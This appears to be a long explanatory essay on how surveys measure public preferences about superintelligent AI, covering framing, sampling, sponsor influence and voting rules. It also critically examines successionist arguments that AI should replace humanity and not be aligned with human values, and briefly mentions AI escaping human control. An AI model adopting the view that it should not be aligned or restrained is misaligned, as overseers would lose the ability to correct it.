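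Vox reports that staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended the symposium. Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* describes a Wall Street Journal essay about technologists with similar views. Neither article measures how common successionism is among AI researchers. The symposium was invitation-only and about successionism, so the attendees weren't typical even of staff at their own companies.

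The main argument that humans should make way for a worthier AI has three premises: AI could have greater moral worth than humans, moral worth is what matters, and loyalty to one's own kind is no reason to prefer less moral worth.

Whether AI could have greater worth than humans depends on what gives a being worth. A superintelligence would easily have more if worth depended on intelligence, but few people think that a clever person matters more than a less clever one. If worth depends on the capacity for good experiences, an AI would have to be conscious, and its reports of bliss would be weak evidence because developers can train a system to produce them. Faggella could reply that he only needs such an AI to be possible. But then his argument supports waiting for an AI that people know to be worthy, which may be very different from whatever companies build first.

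The idea that only worth matters treats people rather like containers for value. It seems to imply that killing a happy person is fine if someone creates a happier one, which most people would reject. A successionist might answer that they only want voluntary replacement. But then consent matters as well as worth, so a human who refuses to be replaced has an objection even if the AI is better.

Sigal Samuel, who wrote the Vox article, argues that things are valuable only to someone, not from the point of view of the universe, and that "we're valuable to us". This is a good reply to anyone who appeals to cosmic progress, such as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who promotes rapid AI development and has written that his movement has no special loyalty to biology. It is less effective against Faggella, because a conscious AI would also be someone, and its life could be valuable to it. To answer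 him, Samuel also needs to claim that humans may give extra weight to their own lives.

That claim conflicts with the premise that loyalty is not a reason to favour humans. Successionists compare a preference for humans with racism, since both favour a group for a trait that seems morally irrelevant. Their critics can compare it with love for one's family. A parent may save her own child before a stranger's without thinking the stranger's child is worth less. Both comparisons have some force, and which is better probably depends on what the loyalty is used to justify. It seems much easier to justify humans refusing to give up their existence than torturing conscious machines for fun.

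Even if all three premises are true, humans might not have to disappear. The universe is so large that AI minds could leave the Earth to us and spread through nearly all the rest, and the total amount of worth would hardly change. Successionists therefore need to explain why humans and AI can't both continue. As Vox describes them, they think it wrong to hold AI back or align it with human values. Their best answer is that an AI humans can't restrain might not leave us the Earth. But that is a reason to fear such an AI and to doubt that it would be a worthy successor.

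Samuel doesn't defend keeping humanity exactly as it is. She points out that humans have always changed, for example when farming altered our diet and jaws, and thinks critics need to say which changes they'd welcome. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress who spoke at the symposium, took the simpler position that AI should remain a tool for human flourishing. His view works well for machines without feelings, but if an AI were conscious, he would have to explain why it was acceptable to use it only as a tool.

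### What the public thinks of replacement

No published poll appears to have asked ordinary people directly about a peaceful, voluntary replacement of humanity by happier or wiser AI. Tegmark's Descendants scenario came close, but his text gives no percentage for it, and the extinction studies by Coleman and colleagues didn't offer participants an AI civilisation to take our place. The 2023 AIMS supplement asked whether a universe with or without humans is better, but the question didn't mention AI successors, and respondents who chose the universe without humans may have been thinking of wildlife.

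The supplement also asked about mind uploading, in which people would move their minds into computers. Respondents read that supporters expect longer lives and greater intelligence, while opponents think people would no longer be truly human. Pauketat and colleagues report that respondents generally opposed it. Uploading is probably the least drastic form of succession, because the people themselves are supposed to survive. It would therefore be surprising if the public were more willing to be succeeded by other beings.

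Another experiment suggests why people might object. Caviola and Ali Ladak asked more than 1,000 Americans to imagine meeting Emma, a warm and friendly colleague, in the year 2100, then learning she was an AI. Participants rated the extent to which Emma had real feelings, from 0 to 100. Caviola told PRISM that they put a human near 100, an ant at perhaps 45 and ChatGPT at about 10. Emma scored only slightly higher than ChatGPT.

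The researchers then gave other groups stronger versions of the story, each of which added something to the last:

| What participants read about Emma | Average rating of her feelings |
|---|---|
| She seems completely human in a video call | Slightly above ChatGPT |
| All experts agree that she is conscious | Between ChatGPT and an ant |
| The participant has also bonded with her over a year | Higher, but still below an ant |
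| She is also an exact digital copy of a human brain | Just below an ant |
| She also has a perfectly humanlike body | About the same as an ant |

In a final version, Emma was a childhood friend. Surgeons had replaced her brain with chips, neuron by neuron, while she reported feeling the same. Her average rating rose above the ant's but was still closer to the ant's than to a chimpanzee's.

If many people doubt that even Emma has feelings, they'll imagine that nobody is happy in a world of "happy" AI successors. They could therefore reject replacement while agreeing with Faggella that consciousness is what matters. If a poll simply described the successors as happy, we couldn't tell whether respondents who rejected replacement were loyal to humans or just didn't believe the description. Caviola emphasised that individual answers varied widely, with some people giving Emma high ratings throughout,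 so part of the public might believe it.

However, believing that AI is conscious might not make people welcome it. Calum Chace, one of the interviewers, said that when he asks audiences at his talks whether the first superintelligence should be conscious, almost everybody says no because they think of the *Terminator* films. This is only an informal impression. The later Corion experiments found no clear effect of sentience on perceived threat, so Chace's audiences may have been afraid of an AI with its own goals rather than of consciousness itself.

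These views could also change as people get used to more advanced AI. Caviola noted that people are bad at predicting how they will feel about a technology that doesn't exist yet. In the experiment with the "harm" button, after only a short conversation with the AI, participants became slightly more willing to believe that it could suffer. People who had lived alongside AI for decades might answer a question about successors quite differently from people today.

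## How wording, labels and samples change the answers

Survey answers about superintelligent AI can change with how the question is asked. Most experiments on this effect measure policy preferences or beliefs about AI, and hardly any measure which long-run arrangements people prefer.

### Why answers about distant futures move easily

The political scientist Philip Converse described non-attitudes in 1964, using interviews in which the same Americans answered the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. One question was whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. Many people changed sides between interviews without any overall trend, as if tossing a coin each time. Converse concluded that only a minority had a firm view on the subject.

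Superintelligence is probably a similar subject for many people. The research firm Public First found that 44% of Americans hadn't known that leading AI companies were trying to create it, and that 23% thought trying was a good idea. Someone who first learns of this goal from a questionnaire has to form an opinion on the spot.

People can also have real opinions that conflict. John Zaller argued in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) that people hold many different thoughts about a political issue and answer from whichever ones come to mind. *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, by the research firm Second Raven, gives an example. In October 2025 the firm asked 500 American adults whether products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, and 50% agreed while 20% disagreed. An AI interviewer then asked what they had been thinking about. Among people who had thought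 only about effects on individuals, 62% agreed and 10% disagreed. Among those who had also considered society, 31% agreed and 39% disagreed.

However, nobody assigned these people a topic to think about, so those who already disliked AI may have been more likely to mention society. Second Raven also recommends the interviewing method it used, so it has an interest in finding fault with ordinary polls.

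The wording of a question can change people's answers even when the facts stay the same, which is called a framing effect. In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. The first would certainly save 200 people, and the second had a one-third chance of saving everybody and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The first programme was chosen by 72% of people, but by only 22% of another group, who read that it would leave 400 people dead. Pollsters can look for such effects by testing several wordings, but rewording a question won't reveal a respondent's view if they don't have one.

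### Human-like language and warnings of catastrophe

Critics of AI journalism often say that phrases such as "the model thinks" mislead the public. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether such language changes opinions. The researchers, from New York University and Boston University, used Prolific to recruit Americans with no background in computer science, and analysed the answers of 815 people who passed a reading test.

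Participants answered questions about AI, read seven or eight pages of articles, and then answered more questions. Four groups read fairly neutral articles about either large language models (the technology behind chatbots) or recommendation systems (which suggest films and products). For each technology, one group read a version that described it in human terms and the other read a plain version. For example, the human-like version said that nobody fully understands how language models "think", while the plain one referred to the mechanisms behind them. A fifth group read warnings about catastrophic AI risks, including an article about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google.

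The table shows average answers on five-point scales. A positive change means more agreement that humans could lose control, more confidence in safety testing, or a better opinion of AI's effect on society.

| What participants read | People | Loss of control, before | Loss of control, after | Change | Change in confidence in testing | Change in view of AI's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
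| Language models, human-like | 175 | 3.17 | 2.88 | −0.29 | +0.18 | +0.13 |
| Language models, plain | 162 | 3.23 | 2.81 | −0.41 | +0.27 | +0.13 |
| Recommendation systems, human-like | 191 | 3.19 | 2.44 | −0.75 | +0.16 | +0.10 |
| Recommendation systems, plain | 190 | 3.18 | 2.49 | −0.69 | +0.13 | +0.05 |
| Warnings of catastrophe | 97 | 3.21 | 3.07 | −0.14 | −0.32 | −0.40 |

Hou and colleagues judged these changes with Bayes factors. A Bayes factor is the probability of the results if there is an effect, divided by their probability if there is none. They treated values between 1/3 and 3 as inconclusive.

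Human-like language made little or no immediate difference. With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other, whether AI will match human teachers. On loss of control, the results were about seven times more probable if human-like language had no effect than if it had one. The study can't rule out a small effect, or one that builds up over years of reading that machines "think" and "decide".

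The warnings substantially changed answers about AI's effect on society (Bayes factor about 147,000) and safety testing (Bayes factor 37). The result for loss of control was inconclusive (Bayes factor 0.68). Average agreement on that measure fell slightly, but it would be odd if reading about AI catastrophes made people less worried about losing control.

The likely explanation is that the questions changed. Before reading, participants judged fairly mild statements, such as that people may rely too much on AI. Afterwards they judged more extreme ones, such as that humans may be unable to turn advanced AI off. Agreement fell in all five groups, but least among people who had read the warnings. Their agreement fell about 0.2 points less than in the groups that read about language models, and about 0.6 points less than in the groups that read about recommendation systems. Hou and colleagues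 didn't report a test of these differences, so they only suggest that the warnings increased concern about control.

The questions about safety testing changed too. The question about AI's effect on society stayed the same, so the drop of 0.40 is the clearest evidence that the warnings changed people's minds. We don't know how long the change lasted, because participants answered straight after reading.

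Most of these measures cover beliefs or forecasts. The closest to outcome preferences were two questions on whether people would still want human doctors and teachers in 10 to 20 years. The evidence on whether the warnings changed those answers was inconclusive.

Another experiment found that information about AI can change policy preferences. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave 2,142 Americans positive or negative messages about AI's effect on the environment. Positive messages reduced support for regulation and increased support for subsidizing AI-enabled technology. Pollsters who give background before a question about superintelligence should therefore probably worry more about which facts they include than about whether they write that AI "thinks".

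### Eight questions about federal oversight

The AI Policy Institute reports that support for federal oversight of advanced AI ranged from 59% to 78% across eight "framings" in its June 2026 poll. All eight questions measured policy preferences.

| Oversight option | Alternative | Oversight | Alternative or opposed | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety and security standards | No regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
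| A bill requiring safety tests before release | Oppose the bill | 71% | 13% | 16% |
| More government review of AI risks | More focus on AI's opportunities | 69% | 19% | 12% |
| Formal safety review, similar to that for new drugs | Companies test their own models | 68% | 20% | 12% |
| Required government review | Voluntary review | 65% | 22% | 14% |
| A formal review process under an executive order | Oppose it | 65% | 19% | 15% |
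| Safety standards set by government | Standards set by companies | 62% | 24% | 14% |
| Government testing for national security risks | Oppose it | 59% | 23% | 18% |

The eight wordings describe different policies, so we can't attribute the whole 19-point range to framing. The alternatives also differed. Oversight got 78% when the alternative was no regulation, but 62% when it was company standards, which would still offer some protection.

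The arguments that respondents read also varied. In the question with 78% support, the standards option mentioned preventing AI from helping to make bioweapons or escaping human control. The question included no argument against regulation, although the AI Policy Institute says its central questions presented regulation with the counterargument. All three support-or-oppose questions included arguments for both sides.

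Support was lowest, at 56% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans, when the question described tests that the federal government was already arranging with AI companies. Some Democrats may have been judging the Trump administration as well as the tests.

The institute could measure the effect of framing alone by describing one policy in different ways to randomly chosen groups. It reports using such split samples for some subjects, but its published results for these eight questions don't give separate group sizes. The results do show that majorities supported several kinds of oversight, even when respondents read that oversight might slow innovation.

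### Names for the technology

Surveys about AI also use words such as "algorithm", "robot" and "automation". Dreksler, Law and colleagues warn in *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (2025) that it's unclear whether the public considers these concepts comparable.

GovAI's 2018 survey, which Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe published in 2019, included two experiments on wording. In one, GovAI randomly assigned each person one of four terms, with about 500 people per term, and asked which technologies used it.

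| Technology | "AI" | "Automation" | "Machine learning" | "Robotics" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual assistants such as Siri | 63% | 67% | 59% | 45% |
| Google Search | 36% | 52% | 45% | 22% |
| Netflix or Amazon recommendations | 28% | 45% | 38% | 18% |
| Driverless cars and trucks | 56% | 68% | 53% | 60% |
| Industrial robots | 40% | 65% | 37% | 68% |

Many of these gaps are far too large to be due to chance. They suggest that people who read "robotics" tend to think of machines in factories, while those who read "machine learning" are more likely to think of software. Polls about a world run by robots and a world run by algorithms might therefore get different answers because respondents imagined different rulers. Centre for the Governance of AI's *Appendix C* describes a separate statistical test for each technology, corrected because running ten tests makes a false positive more likely.

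The other experiment asked whether a technology requires careful management, and the choice of term made almost no difference. 84% agreed about AI, 82% about robots and 82% about "AI and robots". But it's hard to disagree with careful management of any powerful technology, so this statement was unlikely to reveal differences. Dreksler and colleagues cite Zhang and Dafoe as finding little difference between "AI" and "robots" when people identified applications, but that conclusion fits the careful-management experiment instead.

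These results predate ChatGPT, and people may now associate "AI" mainly with chatbots. No published experiment appears to have randomly varied whether the same system is called "superintelligence" or something else, such as "superhuman AI". In *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, the median respondent expected artificial general intelligence in two years, and both human-level AI and superintelligence in five. Specialists often use "artificial general intelligence" and "human-level AI" for roughly the same thing, so the three-year gap suggests that the public understands the terms differently. These forecasts don't show whether the term changes what people want.

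### Agreement, order and "don't know"

The AI Policy Institute's three statements about human control got more support than any of its eight oversight questions. Agreement bias, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content, may help explain the difference. The statements also came without opposing arguments, which may also have raised support.

Pollsters can estimate the bias by giving a statement to one random group and its opposite to another. Suppose a share *a* of people agree with anything, and a share *p* of everyone else really supports the statement. If nobody is unsure, then

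agreement with the statement = *a* + (1 − *a*)*p*

agreement with its opposite = *a* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *p*)

The shares agreeing with the statement and with its opposite add up to 1 + *a*, where *a* is the share of people who would agree with either one. If 86% of one group agreed that AI needs an off switch and 24% of the other group agreed that it doesn't need one, the total would be 110%, so *a* would be 10%. Real support among everyone else would be (86 − 10)/90, or 84%, so the bias would barely change the result. But if the two results were 60% and 55%, *a* would be 15% and real support only 53%.

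The order of options matters most in a long list. A person choosing from twelve futures may stop at the first acceptable one, which would favour those near the top. GovAI dealt with this in its question about applications by randomising the order and keeping "None of the above" last.

If a survey has no "don't know" option, people without a view have to guess or skip the question. Suppose a fifth of respondents chose randomly among Tegmark's twelve futures. Each future, including the one in which AI kills everybody, would get about 1.7% of all votes from these guesses. Small differences between unpopular futures would then mean very little.

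Leaving out people who have no opinion makes support look broader than it is. In the 2024 AIMS survey, for example, 66% of people with an opinion supported a ban on sentient AI, but those supporters would be a minority of the whole sample if more than 24% had no opinion. The share without an opinion also varies by question. In the GovAI survey, 12% couldn't say how much confidence they had in the US military to develop AI in the public interest, compared with 23% for a nonprofit such as OpenAI, which was less familiar in 2018.

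Answers may also depend on whether a question asks what people want for themselves or for the world. A reader commenting on *My hobby running deranged surveys*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suspected that a question about living forever got so much support because it asked what respondents would personally want. People might want that option without thinking the world would be better if everyone had it. This idea is untested, but a poll about long-run arrangements should probably ask both questions, because someone might enjoy being well cared for under AI rule and still think it a bad future for humanity.

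### One future in three wordings

Tegmark's Enslaved God scenario, in which humans confine a superintelligent AI and use what it produces, shows how names and descriptions could change a vote. The same arrangement could appear in a survey in at least three ways:

| Tone | Name | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Human-controlled AI | People keep a superintelligent AI in a closed computer system and decide what it works on. They can use the technology and wealth it produces to help or harm others. |
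| Favourable | Humanity's helper | People keep a superintelligent AI in a secure home and guide its work. They can use the wonderful technology and abundant wealth it produces to help or harm others. |
| Hostile | The enslaved mind | People lock up a superintelligent AI and force it to work. They can use the technology and wealth they extract from it to help or harm others. |

All three versions describe the same arrangement, but their wording may imply different facts. "Secure" suggests that the AI can't escape, while "enslaved" and "force" suggest that it has wishes and perhaps suffers. A respondent who accepts the favourable version and rejects the hostile one could be reasoning well from what she read. To test tone alone, researchers should state in all three versions whether the AI has experiences and how likely it is to escape.

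A fair test would randomly assign respondents to different wordings of this future, keep the other futures identical, and compare how many people choose it under each wording. Respondents should also rate it separately, because they might like it but prefer another future. Names and descriptions could have separate effects, so the researchers would ideally test all nine combinations of the three names and three descriptions.

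The test would need a large sample. When support is near 50%, researchers need about 3.92/*d*² people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference *d* between two groups. A difference of 10 percentage points (*d* = 0.1) requires 392 people per group, and one of 5 points requires 1,568. Detecting 5-point differences between three wordings would take about 4,700 people in total.

If support hardly changed, we could be more confident that people were judging the arrangement itself. If the hostile wording turned a majority into a minority, a single vote on the original list of options would be weak evidence of whether people want humans to control superintelligence.

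### Who answers

Even a well-worded question can give misleading results if the people who answer it don't represent the population being studied. Dreksler and colleagues report that only 18% of 112 AI opinion studies in a research database used probability samples. Another 39% used quotas or other adjustments, and 43% recruited people online without quotas or adjustments.

The best evidence on Prolific is the 2024 AIMS comparison, in which Prolific users were less likely than the main sample to support a ban on sentient AI. Pauketat and colleagues found statistically significant differences between the two samples on 82% of the survey's items. They had chosen Prolific's "representative sample" option, which sets quotas for traits such as age and sex but not for experience with AI. In the Prolific sample, 64% had conversed with an AI or robot, compared with 29% in the main sample, and 16%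 had none of the listed experiences with AI, compared with 48%.

Researchers probably can't correct for the difference between the samples, because the traits and experiences that Pauketat and colleagues measured explained only about 4% of the gap in moral concern for AI. People with more exposure to AI tended to show more moral concern for it, yet the Prolific sample had more exposure and less concern. Neither source provided a probability sample, so although the comparison shows that their results differ, it is weaker evidence about which is right.

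Other studies have found similar problems. The Prolific sample in *Chain of Alignment* (2024) matched American adults fairly well on age, gender and party, but was more optimistic about AI than Pew's 2023 sample. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) says that mentioning generative AI in the study's title may have attracted people who already knew about it. A vaguer title, such as "Views on the future", might attract a wider group.

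The British extinction experiment, the Corion experiments and the study by Hou and colleagues also used Prolific samples. Hou and colleagues' sample was fairly young, with 61% aged 18 to 39. Comparisons between groups within each study are still fair, but the overall level of concern may not match the country's.

### Who pays

Sponsors can influence a poll without falsifying anything, because they choose which questions to ask and which answers to publicise. The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* concludes that there is a "clear disconnect" between AI companies' goals and the public's wishes. That is a reasonable reading of the policy answers, but 67% of respondents in the same poll called solving major scientific challenges a good reason to build superhuman AI. A company that wanted to build it could have headlined that figure instead.

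AI companies have the opposite interest. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024) criticises Google for using a survey with the polling firm Ipsos to celebrate public optimism about AI, while other Ipsos surveys showed growing nervousness. The same firm can produce results that support either view, depending on the questions its clients ask.

The AI Policy Institute describes its work as independent, but it designed its own questionnaire, had its own staff review it, and called the resulting report *The AI Safety Majority*. It also published the full wording, so outsiders can check how its eight oversight questions differ. Publishing the wording is more useful than promising neutrality. It would be better still if a campaign group and an AI company agreed on the questions, and on which figures to headline, before either saw any answers.

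### Findings that survive rewording

Changes in wording and samples often affect the level of support for a policy, but usually not whether more people support it than oppose it. A majority favoured oversight in all eight questions about it, and a majority supported a ban on sentient AI in every AIMS sample, including the one from Prolific. We can therefore be fairly confident that Americans favour oversight, but much less confident that 78% of them do, or that they prefer one popular safeguard to another when support for the two differs by only a few points.

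General feelings about AI are less stable. According to Second Raven, a 2025 Ipsos poll found Americans almost evenly split on whether AI products have more benefits than drawbacks, while a Pew survey the same year found 50% concerned and 10% excited. The questions measure different things, so both results could be right, but neither alone shows whether Americans like AI.

We can roughly test how much room for error a result has. The two 2023 AIMS surveys differed by 7 points on a sentient AI ban, perhaps because of the surrounding questions, and the two 2024 samples differed by 9. If both kinds of error inflated a result by that much, it would be 16 points too high. The 82% who wanted companies to demonstrate control before building smarter-than-human AI would fall to 66%, still a clear majority, while the 58% who opposed companies building superintelligent AI would fall to 42%. The errors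 may not add up like this, and the true figures could be higher than the reported ones, but the second result is clearly more fragile.

People's preferences about outcomes may change even more easily. In the British extinction experiment, a short reminder about long-term consequences raised the share who found extinction uniquely bad by about 27 points. A much smaller shift could easily make a minority of the 59% in the Blue Rose poll who rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI. No pollster appears to have repeated that question with different wording or a different sample.

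## Turning individual choices into a group preference

Even if wording made no difference and every respondent had a settled view, "the future most people prefer" would still depend on how the pollster counted the answers. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 people rank three long-run arrangements. In N, nobody ever builds superintelligence. In E and L, superintelligence exists, but people share all property in E and own it privately in L.

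| People | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | N | E | L |
| 35 | E | L | N |
| 25 | L | E | N |

### Three ways of counting

Under plurality, the option with the most first choices wins. N wins with 40, ahead of E with 35 and L with 25. Pollsters use this rule whenever they ask people to pick one option from a list and report the most popular.

A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option in a head-to-head vote. Here it is E, which beats N by 60 to 40 and L by 75 to 25. N also loses to L by 60 to 40. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* notes that an option can win under plurality even though it would lose to every rival head-to-head.

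The Borda count gives each option points based on its place in each person's ranking. With three options, a first choice gets 2 points, a second choice 1 and a third choice 0. E gets 40 × 1 + 35 × 2 + 25 × 1 = 135 points, L gets 85 and N gets 80, so N, the plurality winner, comes last.

N wins under plurality because the 60 people who prefer either world with superintelligence to N disagree about property and split their votes between E and L. If the pollster took L off the list, its 25 supporters would switch to E, which would win by 60 to 40 even though no one's preferences had changed. The two scenarios with a benevolent AI ruler on Tegmark's list could have split the vote in the same way.

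The Borda count has nearly the opposite problem. Suppose the pollster adds two more versions of N that enforce the ban in different ways, and everyone ranks them just below N. With five options, a first choice earns 4 points, and N now beats E by 280 points to 255. Sixty people still prefer E to N, but N has gained points because its own variants are ranked below it.

These effects also occur with real voters. *Comparing Voting Methods* (Igersheim, Durand and colleagues, 2022) analysed a survey of 2,347 Americans from the days before the 2016 presidential election. A random half judged the four actual candidates, and the other half judged those four plus five more, including Bernie Sanders. Everyone answered under several voting rules. The table shows Hillary Clinton's support in each half.

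| Measure of support for Clinton | Four candidates | Nine candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Picked her as their only choice | 47.7% | 31.4% |
| Approved of her, with no limit on approvals | 50.1% | 39.8% |
| Average score from 0 to 5 | 2.33 | 2.32 |

With nine candidates, Clinton won under plurality voting, Sanders had the highest average score, and the two were statistically tied under approval voting. The researchers wrote in ProMarket that some conservative voters liked Sanders, which was less clear when people could pick only one candidate. Ratings may therefore be better for comparing surveys that offer different lists of futures.

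Counting rules agree on the winner more often than these examples suggest. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) found that even the two rules that agreed least, plurality and the Borda count, produced the same winner in 74% of elections. But the full rankings under different rules were often only weakly related, so which future a survey ranks third and which it ranks sixth may depend heavily on the rule.

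### Head-to-head choices about AI policy

The AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll measured likely voters' preferences among policies rather than outcomes, but it compared each pair of three policies, so we can look for a Condorcet winner.

| Pairing | Chose the first | Chose the second | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory standards or a ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |
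| A ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 19% |

Mandatory standards beat both alternatives, so they are the Condorcet winner. They also win among Democrats, Republicans and independents separately. An option's Borda score is the sum of its head-to-head votes, which gives standards 144 points per 100 voters, the ban 84 and no regulation 25. Standards would probably win under plurality too. If the same voters answered all three questions, at least 44% chose standards over both alternatives, and at most 21% chose the ban over both.

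At least 29% of voters must have chosen the ban over no regulation but standards over the ban, again assuming that the same people answered both questions. The AI Policy Institute itself interprets the 63% support for the ban as mainly a rejection of no regulation. The ban was also temporary, covering systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe, so even people who hope for superintelligence one day could have supported it.

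Standards are the Condorcet winner only among these three policies. A fourth policy, such as standards combined with a limit on computing power, might have beaten standards alone.

The poll's questions about local data centres had a closer result.

| Pairing | Chose the first | Chose the second | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres with AI rules or without them | 73% | 6% | 20% |
| Data centres with AI rules or a local ban | 47% | 38% | 15% |
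| A local ban or data centres without AI rules | 57% | 21% | 22% |

Data centres with AI rules are the Condorcet winner, but they beat the ban by only 9 points. With the poll's effective sample of about 545, the margin of error on that lead is nearly 8 points. Republicans preferred data centres with AI rules to a ban by 54% to 29%, while Democrats split evenly, at 44% each.

Neither 57% nor 38% is the "true" level of support for a local ban, because each figure describes a choice between two particular options.

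Such results are easy to mix up. The AI Policy Institute's press release *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026) reports that 72% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans would accept a local data centre with guardrails. But those figures come from the question whose only alternative was a data centre without AI rules. When voters could choose a ban instead, far fewer in both parties chose the regulated data centre.

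Polls about superintelligence could mislead in the same way. "No superintelligence" might win easily against superintelligence owned by a few companies but lose to superintelligence under democratic control, so a campaigner could accurately report whichever result suited her.

### Arrow's theorem

No way of combining rankings avoids all such problems. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof that, with three or more options, no procedure for turning individual rankings into a group ranking can meet all of these conditions:

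- It works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- It always ranks the options from best to worst, perhaps with ties, and never goes in a circle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking does too.
- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose preferences the group ranking always follows.
- The group's ranking of any two options depends only on how individuals rank those two. This is called independence of irrelevant alternatives.

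Head-to-head voting can break the second condition. Suppose the 25 people who put L first in the original example care so much about private property that they prefer no superintelligence to E. Their ranking becomes L, N, E. Now N beats E by 65 to 35, E beats L by 75 to 25, and L beats N by 60 to 40, so there is no Condorcet winner. A pollster who compared N with E and then matched the winner against L would announce L, while one who compared E with L first and then matched the winner against N would announce N.

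The Borda count breaks the independence condition. If the 40 people who put N first in the original rankings move L above E, and the 35 who put E first move L to the bottom, N overtakes E by 115 points to 95. Yet nobody has changed how they rank N against E, and 60 people still prefer E to N.

Arrow's theorem shows that no procedure can guarantee a satisfactory group preference for every possible set of rankings, but the public's actual rankings on superintelligence may still produce one. *BallotRank* (2026) found a Condorcet winner in all but two of 538 American ranked-choice elections, but in only 74% of 22,309 online polls, many of which had few voters.

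Cycles might be more common with futures than with politicians. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) describes the economist Duncan Black's result that head-to-head voting never produces a cycle if the options lie along a line, each voter likes options less the further they are from their own favourite point, and the number of voters is odd. Many elections roughly fit this pattern because voters place candidates from left to right. But futures differ in who rules, who owns what and whether humans survive, so a single line may not capture people's preferences.

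The theorem also applies only to procedures that use rankings. If people instead give each option a grade, such as "good", "acceptable" or "terrible", ordering the options by median grade meets versions of all five conditions. Arrow acknowledged late in life that his theorem didn't cover this kind of voting. But grades help only if people mean roughly the same thing by them. If some people use "acceptable" for what others would call "terrible", a similar impossibility result applies.

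Some political theorists, following William Riker, think Arrow's theorem makes the "will of the people" an incoherent idea. Others reject one of Arrow's conditions, often independence. Even a clear group preference might not give anyone the moral right to act on it.

### What a first choice leaves out

People's first choices don't show how strongly they prefer a future, which futures they find unacceptable, or how much risk they would take to get what they want. This information matters more when a decision is irreversible, because people who lose the vote can't try again at the next election.

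Suppose the 100 people in the original example also rate each future from 0 to 10:

| Group | N | E | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 who put N first | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 35 who put E first | 6 | 10 | 7 |
| 25 who put L first | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Average | 7.6 | 5.9 | 5.0 |

N now has the highest average but still loses both head-to-head votes. Choosing E would leave 40 people permanently in a world they consider nearly worthless, while everyone finds N at least tolerable. But if those 40 people had rated E at 9 instead of 1, its average would be 9.1 and it would be the obvious compromise. Both cases would produce the same results in a survey that collected only rankings.

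Ratings have the same problem as grades, since one person's 6 may be another's 3. People might also exaggerate their ratings to help their favourite. Igersheim and colleagues found some signs of this when they compared respondents' scores with their answers to a separate question about how much they honestly wanted each candidate to win. But overall, the two sets of answers were very similar.

A pollster could ask a simpler approval question, such as "Could you accept this future as a permanent arrangement?" If people accept anything they rate 5 or higher, all 100 accept N, while 60 accept E and 60 accept L. The answers identify futures that many people would find intolerable, but they don't distinguish a barely acceptable future from a wonderful one.

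The format of approval questions matters too. When the 2016 survey invited people to select all the candidates they wanted, about half of those who saw nine candidates selected only one. Asking for a yes or no on each future would probably work better, because respondents would have to consider them all.

To learn how much risk people would take, a pollster could offer them choices between gambles. Suppose a respondent ranks E first, N second and extinction last. The pollster offers her either N for certain or a gamble with probability *p* of E and otherwise extinction, and varies *p* until the respondent finds the two options equally good. If that happens at *p* = 0.99, she would accept at most a 1% risk of extinction to get E instead of N. Another respondent with the same ranking might accept a 20% risk, so the two could disagree about whether to build superintelligence now.

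These answers would be the most useful for deciding whether to go ahead, but perhaps also the least reliable. Tversky and Kahneman's disease experiment showed that wording can easily change which gamble people choose, and many people struggle with small probabilities. Some would refuse to gamble with humanity's survival at any odds. The answers also mix how much people like E with how much they dislike risk.

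Each method would require a different amount of work from someone judging all twelve of Tegmark's futures, besides reading the descriptions:

| Type of question | What it reveals | Work for twelve futures |
|---|---|---|
| Single choice | The favourite | 1 choice |
| Approval | Which futures are acceptable | 12 yes-or-no answers |
| Rating | Rough strength of preference | 12 scores |
| Full ranking | The preferred future in every pair | An order that settles 66 pairs |
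| Gambles | Acceptable risk | About 50 choices |

The estimate for gambles assumes five choices for each of the ten futures between the respondent's best and worst. Each choice halves the range of possible values of *p*, so five choices narrow it to about 3 percentage points. That would be too coarse to distinguish someone who accepts a 1% risk of extinction from someone who accepts 0.1%.

Respondents may also find it too hard to rank every future. Steven Brams, a leading advocate of approval voting, told Popular Science that voters have great difficulty ranking more than four or five candidates, and futures are less familiar than politicians. A pollster could instead ask each respondent to compare a few random pairs of futures and combine the answers to find a Condorcet winner, but wouldn't learn any individual's full ranking.

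A practical survey could ask people which of the twelve futures they would accept, have them rank their top three, and finish with one or two questions about gambles involving extinction. Each person would give about 20 answers, and the results would show whether many people found the most popular future unacceptable.

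## Open questions and group deliberation

When a poll asks people to vote on twelve futures, they can only choose from that list. Open questions let people answer in their own words. Group deliberation lets them learn about a subject and discuss it before they give their views, and some groups write their own proposals. Researchers have used both methods to study opinions about AI, but hardly ever to ask about long-run arrangements.

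### What people say without a list

In December 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to be interviewed about AI by a version of Claude. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that 80,508 people from 159 countries took part within a week. The interviewer asked a set list of questions and adapted its follow-ups to each person's answers.

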